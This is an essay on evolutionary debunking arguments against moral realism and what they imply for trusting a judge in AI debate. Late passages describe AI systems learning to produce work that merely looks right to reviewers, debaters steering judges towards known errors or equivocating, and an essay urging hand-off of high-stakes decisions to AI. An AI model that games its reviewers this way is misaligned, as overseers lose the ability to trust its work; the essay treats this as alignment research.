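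Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, answers the reliability challenge with an evolutionary version of pre-established harmony. The phrase comes from Leibniz, who thought that mind and body never affect each other but correspond because God coordinated them from the start.

One third-factor explanation starts from the moral premise that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive and reproduce. If survival is good, many of those beliefs will be true, such as the belief that it is good to feed one's children.

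The premise that survival is good is meant to be weak. It requires only that survival is usually better than the alternative for creatures like us. Survival need not be the greatest good, or good in itself, since it may be good only because it makes other good things possible. The premise also allows for creatures so wicked that their survival is bad.

Enoch also thinks there is less to explain than people suppose. Realists don't believe that we are nearly always right about morality, so they need only a modest explanation of a weak correlation between our moral beliefs and the truth. People can then strengthen that correlation by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. It is still a coincidence that what natural selection favours happens to be good. But this one coincidence replaces a separate one for every true moral belief, and Enoch treats it as a disadvantage to weigh against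 realism's advantages.

### Wielenberg on rights

Erik Wielenberg's account starts from the premise that anyone with certain cognitive faculties has rights, according to *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* on Moral Apologetics, a website about moral arguments for God's existence. Believing that there are rights requires those same faculties, so anyone who believes that they have rights is correct, much as anyone who believes that they can think is correct.

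If the premise is true, this explanation connects moral beliefs to moral truths more closely than Enoch's does. But the faculties only make it possible to believe that we have rights. Creatures with the same faculties could wrongly deny that anyone has rights, so something else has to explain why we got it right. Natural selection could perhaps explain this, because someone who thinks it is wrong for others to take their food will probably defend it.

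Wielenberg supports the premise by citing wide agreement that rights depend on such faculties. Moral Apologetics objects that this still assumes rights exist, and that a sceptic may regard our belief in them as part of an evolved illusion. Wide agreement wouldn't trouble such a sceptic, who would expect people with the same evolutionary history to agree.

Lutz adds that Wielenberg treats "making", the relation by which natural facts give rise to moral facts, as a kind of causation. On this view, moral facts have causes but no effects.

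### Skarsaune on pleasure and pain

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses the premise that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. If something will hurt you, you have a reason to avoid it, but the premise leaves open whether anyone else has a reason to help you.

Animals that enjoyed nutritious food, sex and their offspring's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more descendants, so selection spread the tendency to enjoy them. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. Selection therefore led us to value many things by making them pleasant. If pleasure is usually good, those things usually are good, because they are pleasant.

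This explanation doesn't require our ancestors to have detected any moral facts. If selection had made us enjoy chewing bark, we would have thought that chewing bark was good, and it would have been good for us because we enjoyed it. Skarsaune says that evolution "created value and the corresponding attitudes, simultaneously". But if pleasure is good, that fact is independent of evolution.

If pain usually isn't bad, we usually have no more reason to eat food we like than food we dislike, or to have root-canal surgery with an anaesthetic than without one. Many other ordinary beliefs also depend on pain usually being bad, so if it isn't, many or most of our value judgements are false. Street argues against realism by concluding that, if it is true, most of our value judgements are probably false. Skarsaune replies that if pain usually isn't bad, something close to this conclusion is correct,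 and implying a truth is no objection to realism. Realists can therefore answer Street without first proving that pain is usually bad.

Street anticipated an appeal to pain and argued that realists cannot make it. She holds that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature that has it is against it in some way, so its badness seems to depend on an attitude. Skarsaune answers that Street fails to distinguish several mental states, including disliking a sensation, feeling an urge to stop it and judging that it is bad. An animal without concepts can be in pain without judging anything. Realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel claim only that the badness of pain is independent of what anyone judges, not of what the sufferer feels. This reply seems right. Someone in agony who sincerely judges that the agony isn't bad is mistaken, and realists need the badness of pain to be independent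 only of such judgments.

Skarsaune acknowledges that the account has limits. Selection also gave us tendencies that seem unrelated to pleasure, such as returning ill for ill, admiring altruism and treating outsiders worse. In these areas selection may have led us away from the truth. But Skarsaune thinks these tendencies have less influence on our beliefs, because people manage to reject them, whereas almost nobody manages to believe that it is fine to have one's legs broken. Christian ethics rejects revenge, Nietzsche rejected the praise of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders have lower standing.

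### Assuming what is in question

All three accounts start from a moral belief, and Street objects that this begs the question because the debunker has challenged our moral beliefs. Koon compares the realist to an astrologer who is told that the planets can't influence our lives and uses astrology to argue that horoscopes are reliable. Koon makes the same objection to a version on which goodness depends on well-being, since we may find this plausible only because well-being *seems* good to us.

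Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the realist is trying to do. Field granted that our beliefs are true and asked only for an explanation of our reliability, so a realist who answers him can use moral premises. Lutz similarly argues that someone who complains that realists can't explain a correlation has not yet argued that our moral beliefs are unjustified. The three accounts seem fairly good as explanations, since they describe how beliefs could match inert facts without a miracle.

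A person who wonders whether to believe a verdict needs a reason to think that the judge's intuitions match the moral facts. A third-factor explanation provides one only if the person already accepts its premise.

Natural selection would have given us the intuition that pain is bad whether or not pain is bad, so having the intuition is no evidence that it is true. If we assume that pain is bad and pleasure is good, other intuitions become informative. When a friend says a soup is good, they probably enjoy it, so it probably is good for them. But we could have learned the same thing from the non-moral fact that they enjoy it. A third factor connects intuitions with moral truth only through such non-moral facts, so someone who already knows those facts and is unsure only about the moral premise learns nothing about that premise from the judge's intuitions.

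Moral principles raise a related problem. A particular rescue is good because it saved a life, and the fact that rescues aid survival also helps explain why we approve of them. But if "survival is good" is a basic principle, nothing further makes it true, so no third factor could explain both the principle and our belief in it. Some critics conclude that we should give up the principle, because they hold that we should keep a belief only if we think that the fact it is about explains the belief, or that some third thing explains both. We would then have to give up our beliefs about particular rescues too, because the principle connected rescues with goodness.

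A realist can answer that this rule demands too much. Presumably nothing explains why everything is identical to itself, yet we still believe it. Still, the critics seem right that third factors can explain only our beliefs about particular cases and derived principles. Our beliefs about the basic principles must have some other source.

### Moon's pill

Andrew Moon has suggested how realists might use their moral premise without arguing in a circle. In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk (2017) describes the proposal and rejects it.

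Suppose a pill ruins the reasoning of 95% of the people who take it. If you take one, you should presumably stop trusting your own mind. But suppose a trustworthy scientist told you beforehand that you are among the 5% who are immune, and you take the pill with this in mind. Moon thinks you never acquire a reason to doubt yourself, because you believe you are immune, even though you need your mind to hold that belief. A premise such as "survival is good" might protect our moral beliefs in the same way, but Moon says he does not know whether realists are in a comparable position.

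Klenk has doubts about the pill case itself. If Anton is immune and Bert is not, but Bert has an equally vivid memory of a scientist telling him he is immune, nothing in their experience distinguishes them. So the testimony protects Anton only if we count facts that he cannot check by introspection.

Even if we do count them, Klenk argues, the moral case lacks two features that make the pill case work. The scientist hasn't taken the pill, but evolution has influenced everyone's moral faculties. The scientist also spoke before you took the pill, whereas we never had a chance to form moral beliefs before evolution influenced them. If the pill affected only colour vision, you could still use your memory of the scientist's words to defend your colour vision. To use the same strategy in ethics, realists would need information from outside moral thinking that bears on whether moral thinking is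 reliable.

Evolutionary biology could explain why moral intuitions are reliable if moral beliefs had to be true to be useful, but Klenk agrees with Street that moral beliefs can be useful without being true.

Klenk assumes for the sake of argument that evolution threatens our moral beliefs, and realists who reject this assumption don't need a deflector. But a person who consults a debate wants a positive reason to trust the judge. For that, they need a source free of the suspected influence, like the scientist who never took the pill. Another human judge wouldn't do, and neither would an AI debater that learned its moral views from people.

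### The comparison with sight

Realists often reply that the charge of circularity would apply to everything. Nobody can show that sight is reliable without at some point looking at something. In Klenk's example, someone checks whether their mathematical beliefs are reliable by calculating the 42nd decimal of pi and comparing the result with what they believe it to be. Parfit, in *On What Matters*, imagines a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumptions about what time it is. Nobody could meet this demand, but that doesn't suggest the clock is wrong.

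*Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (Berker 2014) argues that one of Street's two main arguments comes down to the old problem of justifying our most basic faculties without relying on them. Berker considers this one of the hardest problems in philosophy, but thinks evolution adds little to it. Giving up realism doesn't solve it, because Street's own view, on which truths about value depend on our attitudes, faces it too. Street's other argument does make real use of evolution, but Berker thinks realists can answer it by distinguishing what causes a moral fact from what it holds in virtue of. Street's own view also relies on that distinction.

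The comparison with sight is a good reply to anyone who thinks circularity alone discredits a belief. But an astrologer could make the same comparison, so it isn't enough to justify trusting a faculty. Sight also has some advantages that moral intuition seems to lack.

We can use sight to discover that sight is unreliable. People who studied eyes using their own eyes discovered the blind spot, colour blindness and many illusions, and they could have discovered much worse faults. They can also check what they see by touch. A third-factor explanation is much less likely to show that our moral intuitions are unreliable. If we start from the premise that survival is good, and then learn that selection made us value survival, we are bound to conclude that selection led us towards the truth.

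According to our explanation of sight, the things we see also help to produce our beliefs about them, and it would be worrying to learn that they didn't. If we discovered that a clock's hands were painted on, as in Parfit's example, we could know that we should stop relying on it even if we didn't know the time. Debunkers think we have made a similar discovery about our moral beliefs. Realists can reply that painted hands are right only twice a day, while selection pushes us towards goodness all the time, but this reply depends on the moral premise again.

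### Creatures with other values

Suppose creatures elsewhere evolved to admire cruelty, and their moral views are as coherent as ours. They could assume that cruelty is good, observe that their history led them to believe this, and conclude that their intuitions are reliable. Street mentions an ideally coherent Caligula and someone who cares only about counting blades of grass. There are countless such systems of values, and Street compares a realist who insists that ours is the true one, with no independent reason to think so, to a person who insists they won the New York Lottery just because they entered it.

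The objection affects the three accounts differently. Selection favours survival and reproduction wherever it operates, so Enoch can doubt whether evolved creatures could be indifferent to them. But such creatures could disagree with us about *whose* survival is good. Skarsaune's premise allows for very different tastes. If the creatures enjoy rotten meat, rotten meat is usually good for them, and they are right to think so. On Wielenberg's premise, they have rights as long as they have the faculties, even if they all deny having rights. Each account can accommodate some creatures with other values, but appealing to its premise cannot refute creatures who reject that premise.

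Realists have replied that the lottery is a bad comparison. A ticket holder shouldn't be confident of having won, because the draw gives every ticket the same tiny chance. But the moral truth wasn't drawn at random, so realists see no reason to give every coherent system the same probability, and they can consider it far more likely that pain is bad than that it is good. They can also distinguish luck in getting good judgement from luck in using it. Someone who narrowly escaped growing up in a cult was lucky, but that doesn't give them a reason to doubt their current beliefs.

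Hopster (2019) argues that whether Street's challenge succeeds depends on the reference class, the set of value judgements we count as ones we could have endorsed. If this set includes every conceivable system of values, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for ours to be right. The coincidence is much smaller if the set includes only what creatures like us might have believed. Hopster concludes that the challenge fails against realism in general but can succeed against particular realist views.

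These replies seem good enough to let a realist go on believing that torture is wrong, but they are less useful to someone choosing a judge. Suppose a panel of the cruel creatures and a panel of humans hear the same debate and reach opposite verdicts. Each panel can explain its own reliability. We would believe the humans because we already agree with them about cruelty. That is reasonable, but it means we haven't learned from their verdict that cruelty is wrong.

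### The two children

To make Alice and Bob's two cases as similar as possible, suppose that the distant stranger is also a child. The three accounts have these implications:

| Account | Moral premise | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enoch | Survival is at least somewhat good | Both deaths are bad | How much we must do to prevent either |
| Wielenberg | Certain faculties are enough for having rights | Both children have rights, if they have the faculties | Whether these include a right to rescue |
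| Skarsaune | Pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for whoever feels it | Drowning and starving are bad for the children | Whether anyone else has a reason to help |

Distance appears nowhere in the table. Alice and Bob can both accept every premise in it and still disagree.

The accounts also have trouble with the easier half of the comparison. Enoch's account best explains why people value their own survival and that of their relatives and allies. It less clearly explains a judge's belief that a stranger's survival is good. Wielenberg's premise may not cover a very young child, who can't yet think about rights. And if pain is bad only for the person who feels it, Skarsaune's premise gives a passer-by no reason to wade into the pond. One could add that everybody has a reason to prevent anyone's pain, a claim that Skarsaune distinguishes from the premise. But Bob could also accept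 this claim and say that the reason is stronger when the person in pain is nearby.

Skarsaune allows that selection may have misled us in some areas, including how we treat outsiders. If most people now reject the tendency to count outsiders for less, that suggests selection doesn't control their beliefs about it. But we would still need some other explanation of why rejecting it brings them closer to the truth.

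### From easy claims to contested ones

A realist might hope that success on easy moral questions carries over to hard ones. The same judge who thinks that pain is bad and that children should live also has an intuition about whether distance matters morally. If a third factor explains why the judge is right about pain, perhaps we can trust the judge about distance too.

This depends on why the judge is right about pain. A child who has learned the multiplication table up to ten times ten from a song will get those products right, but we wouldn't rely on that child for 17 × 28, as we might if the child had learned how to multiply. On third-factor accounts, the judge's intuitions about easy cases seem more like the memorised products. They are true because selection favoured survival, or pleasant activities, and these happen to be good. Nothing in this explanation implies that the judge has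 a general ability to recognise what matters morally.

Reflection might supply that ability. On Enoch's account, people can start with a few roughly correct beliefs and refine them, and a debate between capable opponents is a good way to do so. In mathematics, this can yield a lot of knowledge because a small number of truths settles a huge number of others. Morality seems less tightly connected. Starting from the claims that survival is good and pain is bad, Alice can build a consistent view on which distance is morally irrelevant, while Bob can build one on which it matters. A debate will expose any contradictions in either view, but there may be none.

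The realist could add further claims to the starting point, but claims that everyone accepts probably won't settle whether Alice or Bob is right. Any that are strong enough to settle it will be about as controversial as the original question, and the realist will have to explain why the people who reject them went wrong.

Cuneo (2018), in *The Evolutionary Challenge to Knowing Moral Reasons*, also finds third-factor views open to various objections. Cuneo instead defends realists by pointing out that the debunker has to make an ambitious claim about how far evolution shaped our moral thinking, which realists can plausibly reject. A judge could then have formed an accurate view of distance by other means. But Cuneo grants that realists would still need to explain what links moral judgements to moral facts.

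### When the judge has to accept the premise

In a debate, the judge has to accept or reject the moral premise of a third-factor explanation like any other claim. Suppose Alice argues that the judge's intuitions are fairly reliable because survival is good and selection led us to value it. The judge will agree that survival is good, but if selection did lead us to value it, the judge would agree whether or not it were good, so this agreement doesn't support the premise. Bob is unlikely to challenge the premise, since doing so would probably lose him the debate. If every judge accepted some false moral premise as firmly as this one, debaters would learn not to challenge it either.

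Bob can also offer a third-factor explanation, starting from the premise that we owe more to people who are near us. He can say that nearness makes us owe them more and also explains why we believe we do, by the same evolutionary story that Alice could use to debunk the belief. He can then conclude that the judge's feeling that distance matters is reliable. This argument has the same form as Enoch's. Alice will rightly object that its premise is exactly what they are debating. However, anyone who seriously wondered whether survival is good could make the same objection to Enoch's premise, which looks more respectable mainly because hardly anyone wonders about that.

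Skarsaune's defence is that if pain isn't usually bad, we have no hope of moral knowledge anyway. This works for pain because so many of our other beliefs depend on its being bad. Bob can't defend his premise that nearness matters morally in the same way. If nearness made no moral difference, we might have to send a lot more money abroad, but most of our moral beliefs could stay as they are. Alice can't use the defence for the opposite premise either, because if nearness does matter, most people were right about charity all along.

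## Reason, conceptual truth and causally active moral facts

A third-factor explanation covers only those intuitions that selection happened to steer towards the good, and it doesn't cover intuitions about whether distance matters morally. Realists can also connect a judge's intuitions with moral truth by attributing them to a general ability to reason, by holding that some moral truths are built into moral concepts, or by holding that moral facts have causal effects.

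### Reasoning beyond what selection favoured

Natural selection presumably favoured a general capacity to reason because it helped people hunt, make tools and deal with each other. Much later, some of their descendants used this capacity for higher mathematics, although understanding infinite sets had not helped their ancestors survive. Derek Parfit, Michael Huemer, William FitzPatrick, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek with Peter Singer have suggested, in different ways, that people could have reached moral truths by reasoning too.

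De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede most of common-sense morality to the debunkers and defend one principle, that we have reason to promote everyone's well-being impartially. Crisp (2025) sets out their defence in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. Accepting the principle may have no survival value, but being rational certainly does. If reason alone can establish the principle, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things being equal. De Lazari-Radek and Singer see signs of this convergence among leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism.

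This would help Alice, since well-being counts the same wherever a person lives. But Crisp points out that people can defend other principles in the same way. We should expect selection to produce creatures that care somewhat more about themselves and their relatives than about others, which is neither pure impartiality nor pure egoism. So an egoist can also claim to have found their principle by reason, as can someone who finds it self-evident that we owe more to our own children. Crisp also doubts the convergence, because the religious traditions mostly tie duties to social roles and to returning favours.

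*Evolution and impartiality* adds a dilemma. If evolution debunks our partiality towards ourselves and our families, it also debunks our conviction that suffering is bad, and we then have much less reason for impartial concern for others. If that conviction can be defended, the argument against partiality fails.

FitzPatrick wants to save more of ordinary morality. In a passage McKay quotes, FitzPatrick says we believe the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong because we have grasped *why* it is wrong, namely that it is cruel and demeaning and deprives girls of important goods for arbitrary reasons. On this view, evolution supplied the raw abilities, and people then trained them by standards of their own.

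McKay objects that moral reflection needs a starting point. People need some idea of what makes actions wrong before they can count arbitrariness as a reason against a practice, and McKay traces that idea to evolved intuitions and emotions. Similarly, a scientist who gets inaccurate data from incompetent assistants can't make the data accurate by thinking carefully about it. The scientist might correct the data with knowledge from another source, but McKay thinks ethics has no other source.

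Realists could look for moral intuitions that natural selection did not shape. Huemer suggests purely formal ones, such as the intuition that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, replies that formal principles don't seem enough to support one moral view over another, even when combined with the non-moral facts. Alice and Bob can both respect these principles and still disagree. Shafer-Landau would rather start from beliefs that seem useless for survival, such as concern for distant peoples. McKay answers that having escaped selection counts against an intuition, since selection weeded out unreliable eyes and ears.

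Reasoning helps somewhat, even from doubtful starting points. Suppose there are 1,000 possible moral codes, of which one is true, and only 10 of them, including the true one, are consistent. Someone who picks a code at random has a 0.1% chance of picking the true one. A perfect reasoner who picks at random from the consistent codes has a 10% chance. But if five of those 10 codes treat distance as irrelevant, the perfect reasoner has only a 50% chance of being right about distance.

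### The same argument for AI

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to AI systems. Evolution gave humans intelligence and intuitions because these helped them reproduce, and humans gained some philosophical knowledge anyway. AI developers can aim at philosophical ability directly, so their systems might gain more. Even without that aim, AI systems might gain the ability if superintelligence requires general intelligence that also works in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. A companion essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), argues that such systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions.

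The analogy assumes that humans know things they can't verify. This is plausible for one of the essay's examples, that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. But the debunker disputes that humans have such knowledge of moral truths.

Bentham's Bulldog also admits that reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more coherent, so a system with wrong starting points might stay wrong. AI systems that learn from human writing will start with many of our intuitions, which Bentham's Bulldog finds reassuring in one respect, because a system that can't feel pain may still learn from people that pain is bad. But the system would learn this whether or not it was true, and it would learn our attitudes to distant strangers in the same way.

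One of the essay's proposals is close to the idea behind debate. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so philosophers could grade AI systems, the improved systems could grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward skill rather than agreement. (According to the essay, Carl Shulman's plan to select AI reasoners by their success on checkable questions is arguably more promising.) However, the essay concedes that the ideal Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. The process could then produce a brilliant Alice and an equally brilliant Bob, and a judge who rewarded philosophical skill would have no reason to prefer either.

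### Does debunking spread to other beliefs?

Realists can also ask why debunkers single out ethics. Suppose we argue that selection made our moral beliefs useful, that only other moral beliefs confirm them, and that it would therefore be a massive coincidence if they were true. Shafer-Landau points out that we can replace "moral" with "perceptual" throughout. Selection made our perceptual beliefs useful too, and we can confirm them only through more perception, but almost nobody concludes that perception gives us no knowledge.

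Debunkers reply that natural selection favoured accurate perception because false perceptual beliefs are dangerous. Someone who sees the edge of a cliff as two metres further away than it is may walk off it. A false moral belief, they say, may be just as useful as a true one. Shafer-Landau answers that we know cliffs are dangerous only because people have seen what happens to those who fall off them. If debunkers may use some perceptual beliefs to defend perception, realists may use some moral beliefs to defend moral intuition.

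That is a fair point about what each side may assume, but inert moral facts, unlike cliffs, do not help to explain our beliefs about them.

Shafer-Landau's argument works better for beliefs we reach by thought alone. We know that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time, although that fact presumably never caused anything. Debunkers also need philosophical premises that no experiment confirms. *Debunking Arguments* similarly holds that if debunking undermines our moral beliefs, it undermines our mathematical ones, and that people miss this partly because they confuse arithmetic with logic. Working out how many wolves are left in a cave, for instance, takes only logic, so the usefulness of getting it right doesn't show that selection tracked facts about numbers.

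A debunker could accept this and deny that numbers exist too, as Hartry Field did. For everyone else, it is a good reason not to abandon confident moral beliefs just because moral facts have no effects.

It gives less support to someone who is wondering whether to trust a judge. Shafer-Landau concedes that a person who seriously doubts their moral faculties can't restore confidence by consulting them. Similarly, someone dizzy from spinning may feel sure that west is to the left, but needs a familiar landmark to check. Shafer-Landau tentatively suggests that realists might find an independent check by showing that moral intuition belongs to the same faculty that gives us other knowledge by thought alone, a faculty we already have reason to trust. Shafer-Landau considers it unsettled whether this can work.

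### Moral fixed points

Another way to avoid relying on a special moral faculty is to rely on our understanding of words and concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, argue that certain moral claims are conceptual truths. Their examples include these:

- It is wrong to humiliate people simply for pleasure.
- It is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you.
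- There is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and costs very little.

The claims apply to beings like us in worlds like ours, and "wrong" here allows that something else might outweigh the wrongness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think the concept "wrong" by its nature applies to humiliating people for pleasure. They give four signs of a conceptual truth. If it is true, it is necessarily true. It helps to mark the boundaries of its subject, so that a code with none of the fixed points wouldn't be a *moral* code. Denying it tends to bewilder people who understand the concepts. People can know it just by understanding those concepts and how they are related.

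This would answer one of Street's arguments. Her comparison with a lottery assumes that our concepts place no limits on what the moral truth could be. If most imaginable codes aren't moral codes, they were never candidates for the moral truth. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add that selection is unlikely to have distorted our sense of what counts as a conceptual truth, because that sense is an offshoot of general reasoning, like the ability to do set theory.

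Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that our concepts support at most a conditional claim: *if* anything is wrong, slaughtering people for fun is. They compare the view that such moral claims are conceptual truths to a Christian's view that it is a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence. Understanding our concepts can't show that God exists or that anything is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that being a slaughter for fun is enough to make an act wrong. But someone could have a rival concept, "wrong-anti", that guides their choices and blame just as "wrong" guides ours, and that applies to *stopping* such a slaughter. If concepts alone are enough to make moral claims true, this person's claims seem true as well.

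That is a serious objection to the theory, but it makes little difference to most debates. Alice and Bob both assume that some things are wrong, so they can draw the same conclusions from the conditional claim as from the original one.

The larger problem for debate is that the fixed points settle very little. The one about easy help covers a refugee ten thousand miles away as well as the child in the pond, so it rules out an extreme Bob who says that distant strangers give us no moral reason to do anything. But the actual Bob can agree that we have some reason to send money and say that it is weaker than our reason to wade into the pond. The claim that distance is irrelevant doesn't seem to be a fixed point itself, because many people who use moral words competently deny it without bewildering anyone.

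Some conceptual truths aren't obvious. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mention that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, which was far from obvious before 1963. Perhaps the irrelevance of distance is another such truth. But then ordinary competence with moral words wouldn't be enough to see it, and we would need some other reason to trust a judge who claimed to. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau leave open how much further moral knowledge we can infer from the fixed points.

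Conceptual moral truths could still serve as a minimum standard in debates. A debater whose principle implies that we may humiliate people for fun should lose, and a judge who disagrees is probably unfit for the role. But a debate is seldom needed when all competent speakers already accept the answer.

### Moral facts with effects

Naturalist realists such as Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and Peter Railton think that moral facts are natural facts that have effects, including on what people believe. They therefore reject the assumption that moral facts have no effects, which has caused much of the trouble so far.

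Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, criticise Cornell realism, a version of naturalism that Boyd and Sturgeon helped to develop. On this view, moral properties are natural kinds, like water. They are identical to, or depend on, properties we can describe by what they do, and these properties causally regulate how we use moral words. People used the word "water" for the same stuff long before they knew any chemistry, because that stuff kept affecting them. Wrongness might similarly have kept our use of "wrong" roughly accurate.

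Sturgeon used this approach to answer Harman's challenge about the burning cat. If setting fire to the cat had not been wrong, the act would have had to differ in some natural way, for instance by causing the cat no pain, and you would then have judged it differently. Railton described how moral facts might influence opinion over time. A society that neglects some group's interests creates discontent, and the resulting unrest pressures people to take those interests into account.

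If this is right, the reliability challenge is much easier to answer. A judge's intuition could respond to wrongness roughly as a thermometer responds to heat. Evolutionary explanations of our moral beliefs would also be less of a threat, because the natural causes of those beliefs could include moral facts. Debaters could then show a judge the moral facts of a case the same way they show the price of food aid.

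Naturalism has considerable drawbacks. First, it means giving up robust realism. Many robust realists doubt that any natural property could be what we mean by wrongness. For any proposed property, we can ask whether an act might have it without being wrong. A life-saving operation without anaesthetic causes great pain but might not be wrong, so causing great pain and being wrong are presumably different properties. Naturalists then have to find a property that avoids such counterexamples.

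Street argues that they can't do this without relying on the moral judgements that evolution has influenced. Consider two natural properties:

- being a failure to prevent serious harm at little cost
- being a failure to prevent serious harm *nearby* at little cost

Both properties could affect a judge. Someone who is horrified by the pond case and barely moved by the famine may be very good at detecting the second property. But Alice and Bob's dispute is partly about which property is closer to wrongness, and being good at detecting one of them doesn't settle that.

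On Boyd's view, the word "wrong" refers to whichever property regulates our use of it. If nearness is part of that property, Bob is right. Boyd's view makes widespread moral error less likely, but if a different property regulated another society's use of "wrong", that society could call an act wrong that we call permissible without either side being mistaken. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who imagined such a society on a "Moral Twin Earth", thought we would still regard the two sides as genuinely disagreeing.

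Railton's mechanism also seems weakest where Alice and Bob need it most. Discontented workers can strike against people who neglect them, but starving refugees ten thousand miles away can do little to people who don't send money. Donors might therefore keep believing that distance matters whether or not it does.

Shafer-Landau thinks robust realists could accept moral causes as well. Economic and biological facts depend on physical facts and still cause things, so irreducible moral facts might too. But if the natural facts are enough to produce the judge's reaction, the judge will react the same way whether or not those facts make the act wrong. So the wrongness could count as a cause of the verdict without making the verdict evidence of wrongness.

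### The reasoner, the speaker and the observer

Suppose three people could judge Alice and Bob: a logician who never misses a bad inference, a shop assistant who uses moral words as competently as anyone, and a relief worker who has lived for decades among both donors and refugees.

If general reason leads to moral truth, the logician is the best choice of judge, and an AI system that reasoned even better might be preferable. But the best human reasoners already disagree about ethics. Crisp thinks philosophers who recognise their opponents as equals should suspend judgement, but a judge who has to pick a winner can't do that.

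If moral knowledge comes from competence with concepts, a shop assistant is as good a judge as a moral philosopher, at least of the fixed points. A jury drawn from the general public would be good enough, and we would have no reason to expect an AI judge with superhuman abilities to do much better, except at working out what the fixed points imply.

If naturalists are right, the relief worker has an advantage, having seen more of what happens when people give and when they don't. An AI judge would need evidence from many different lives, and what people in rich countries have written about poor countries could leave out much of that evidence. Whether or not naturalists are right, the relief worker will know more of the non-moral facts, but debaters can tell the other two many of them.

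The three judges may well disagree, and we can't settle who is right by holding a debate about metaethics without first choosing a judge for that one. Someone who is unsure which theory is correct can still get some evidence from a verdict. Suppose there is a 30% chance that general reason reaches the truth about distance. If it does, the logician says "yes" with probability 0.9 when distance is irrelevant and 0.3 when it isn't. If it doesn't, the logician says "yes" with probability 0.6 either way. The overall probabilities of a "yes" are then

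0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 if distance is irrelevant, and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51 if it isn't.

The likelihood ratio is about 1.35, so a "yes" raises the probability that distance is irrelevant from 50% to 57.5%. If we were certain that general reason works in ethics, the same verdict would raise it to 75%.

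## What the judge's intuitions would have to track

How much weight a verdict about distance deserves depends partly on which theory of moral knowledge is right. But we can state the conditions a judge would have to meet without choosing a theory. They are the same for the logician, the shop assistant and the relief worker, though each might meet them for different reasons.

Unless the debaters supply moral information of their own, a verdict tells us no more about a basic moral claim than the judge's dispositions do. The dispositions therefore have to be informative, and the debate has to bring the information out. This requires four things:

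1. The judge's leaf judgements are better than chance on the questions that debaters actually raise.
2. The judge's errors are not in places where a debater can steer towards them.
3. Good arguments move the judge more than persuasive bad ones do.
4. The judge starts from moral beliefs from which good argument leads towards the truth.

If any of these fails badly enough, the verdict may be no evidence at all, however well the judge does on the others.

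### Better than chance on which questions?

If 80% of the features that debaters argue about are morally irrelevant, a judge who calls every feature irrelevant is right 80% of the time, but the verdicts are no evidence of which features are irrelevant. "Better than chance" therefore has to mean a likelihood ratio above 1, so that the judge is more likely to call a feature irrelevant when it is irrelevant than when it is relevant.

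The reliability of the judge's intuitions also depends on which questions we count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that someone can be right more often than wrong over a large class of questions and still do badly on a narrow one, such as trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. Most moral questions in ordinary life are easy, such as whether to return a lost wallet, so debaters have no reason to spend their turns on them. They will ask about cases the judge has probably never thought about, such as a button that lowers a rope in another country.

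Butterfill's lecture notes *Reflective Equilibrium* raise a similar problem for moral philosophy. They conclude that we can't use our immediate judgements about philosophers' invented scenarios as premises if we want knowledge, because those scenarios probably involve unfamiliar situations. This standard may be too strict for a debate, since a likelihood ratio above 1 demands much less than knowledge. But a judge's good record on familiar cases, such as lost wallets, gives little reason to trust the same judge on unfamiliar ones involving buttons and ropes.

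### Errors that a debater can reach

Suppose Bob is defending a false answer and has 20 possible lines of argument, each ending in a different leaf judgement. The judge gets any one of these wrong with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one line ends in an error is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If Bob knows where the errors are and can keep Alice from changing the subject, he can usually win before a judge who is right 95% of the time.

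Training teaches debaters which errors the judge tends to make. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the same pressure on AI systems that do safety research for human reviewers. The systems learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In many sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, but experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. If moral facts have no effects, no experiment will correct a judge who is wrong about whether distance matters morally.

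### Good arguments and persuasive ones

A good argument here is one whose conclusion follows from its premises, whose words keep the same meaning throughout, and whose factual claims are right. Whether its basic moral premises are true is a separate matter, which depends on the judge's starting points.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry that a debater could defend a false claim by using a word in different senses in different steps. The debater might first get agreement that we "ought" to prevent famine, meaning only that it would be good to, and later get agreement that someone who doesn't do what they "ought" has acted wrongly. If people judge each small claim separately, nobody sees the switch. Buhl and colleagues note that some protocols punish this sort of inconsistency and others don't.

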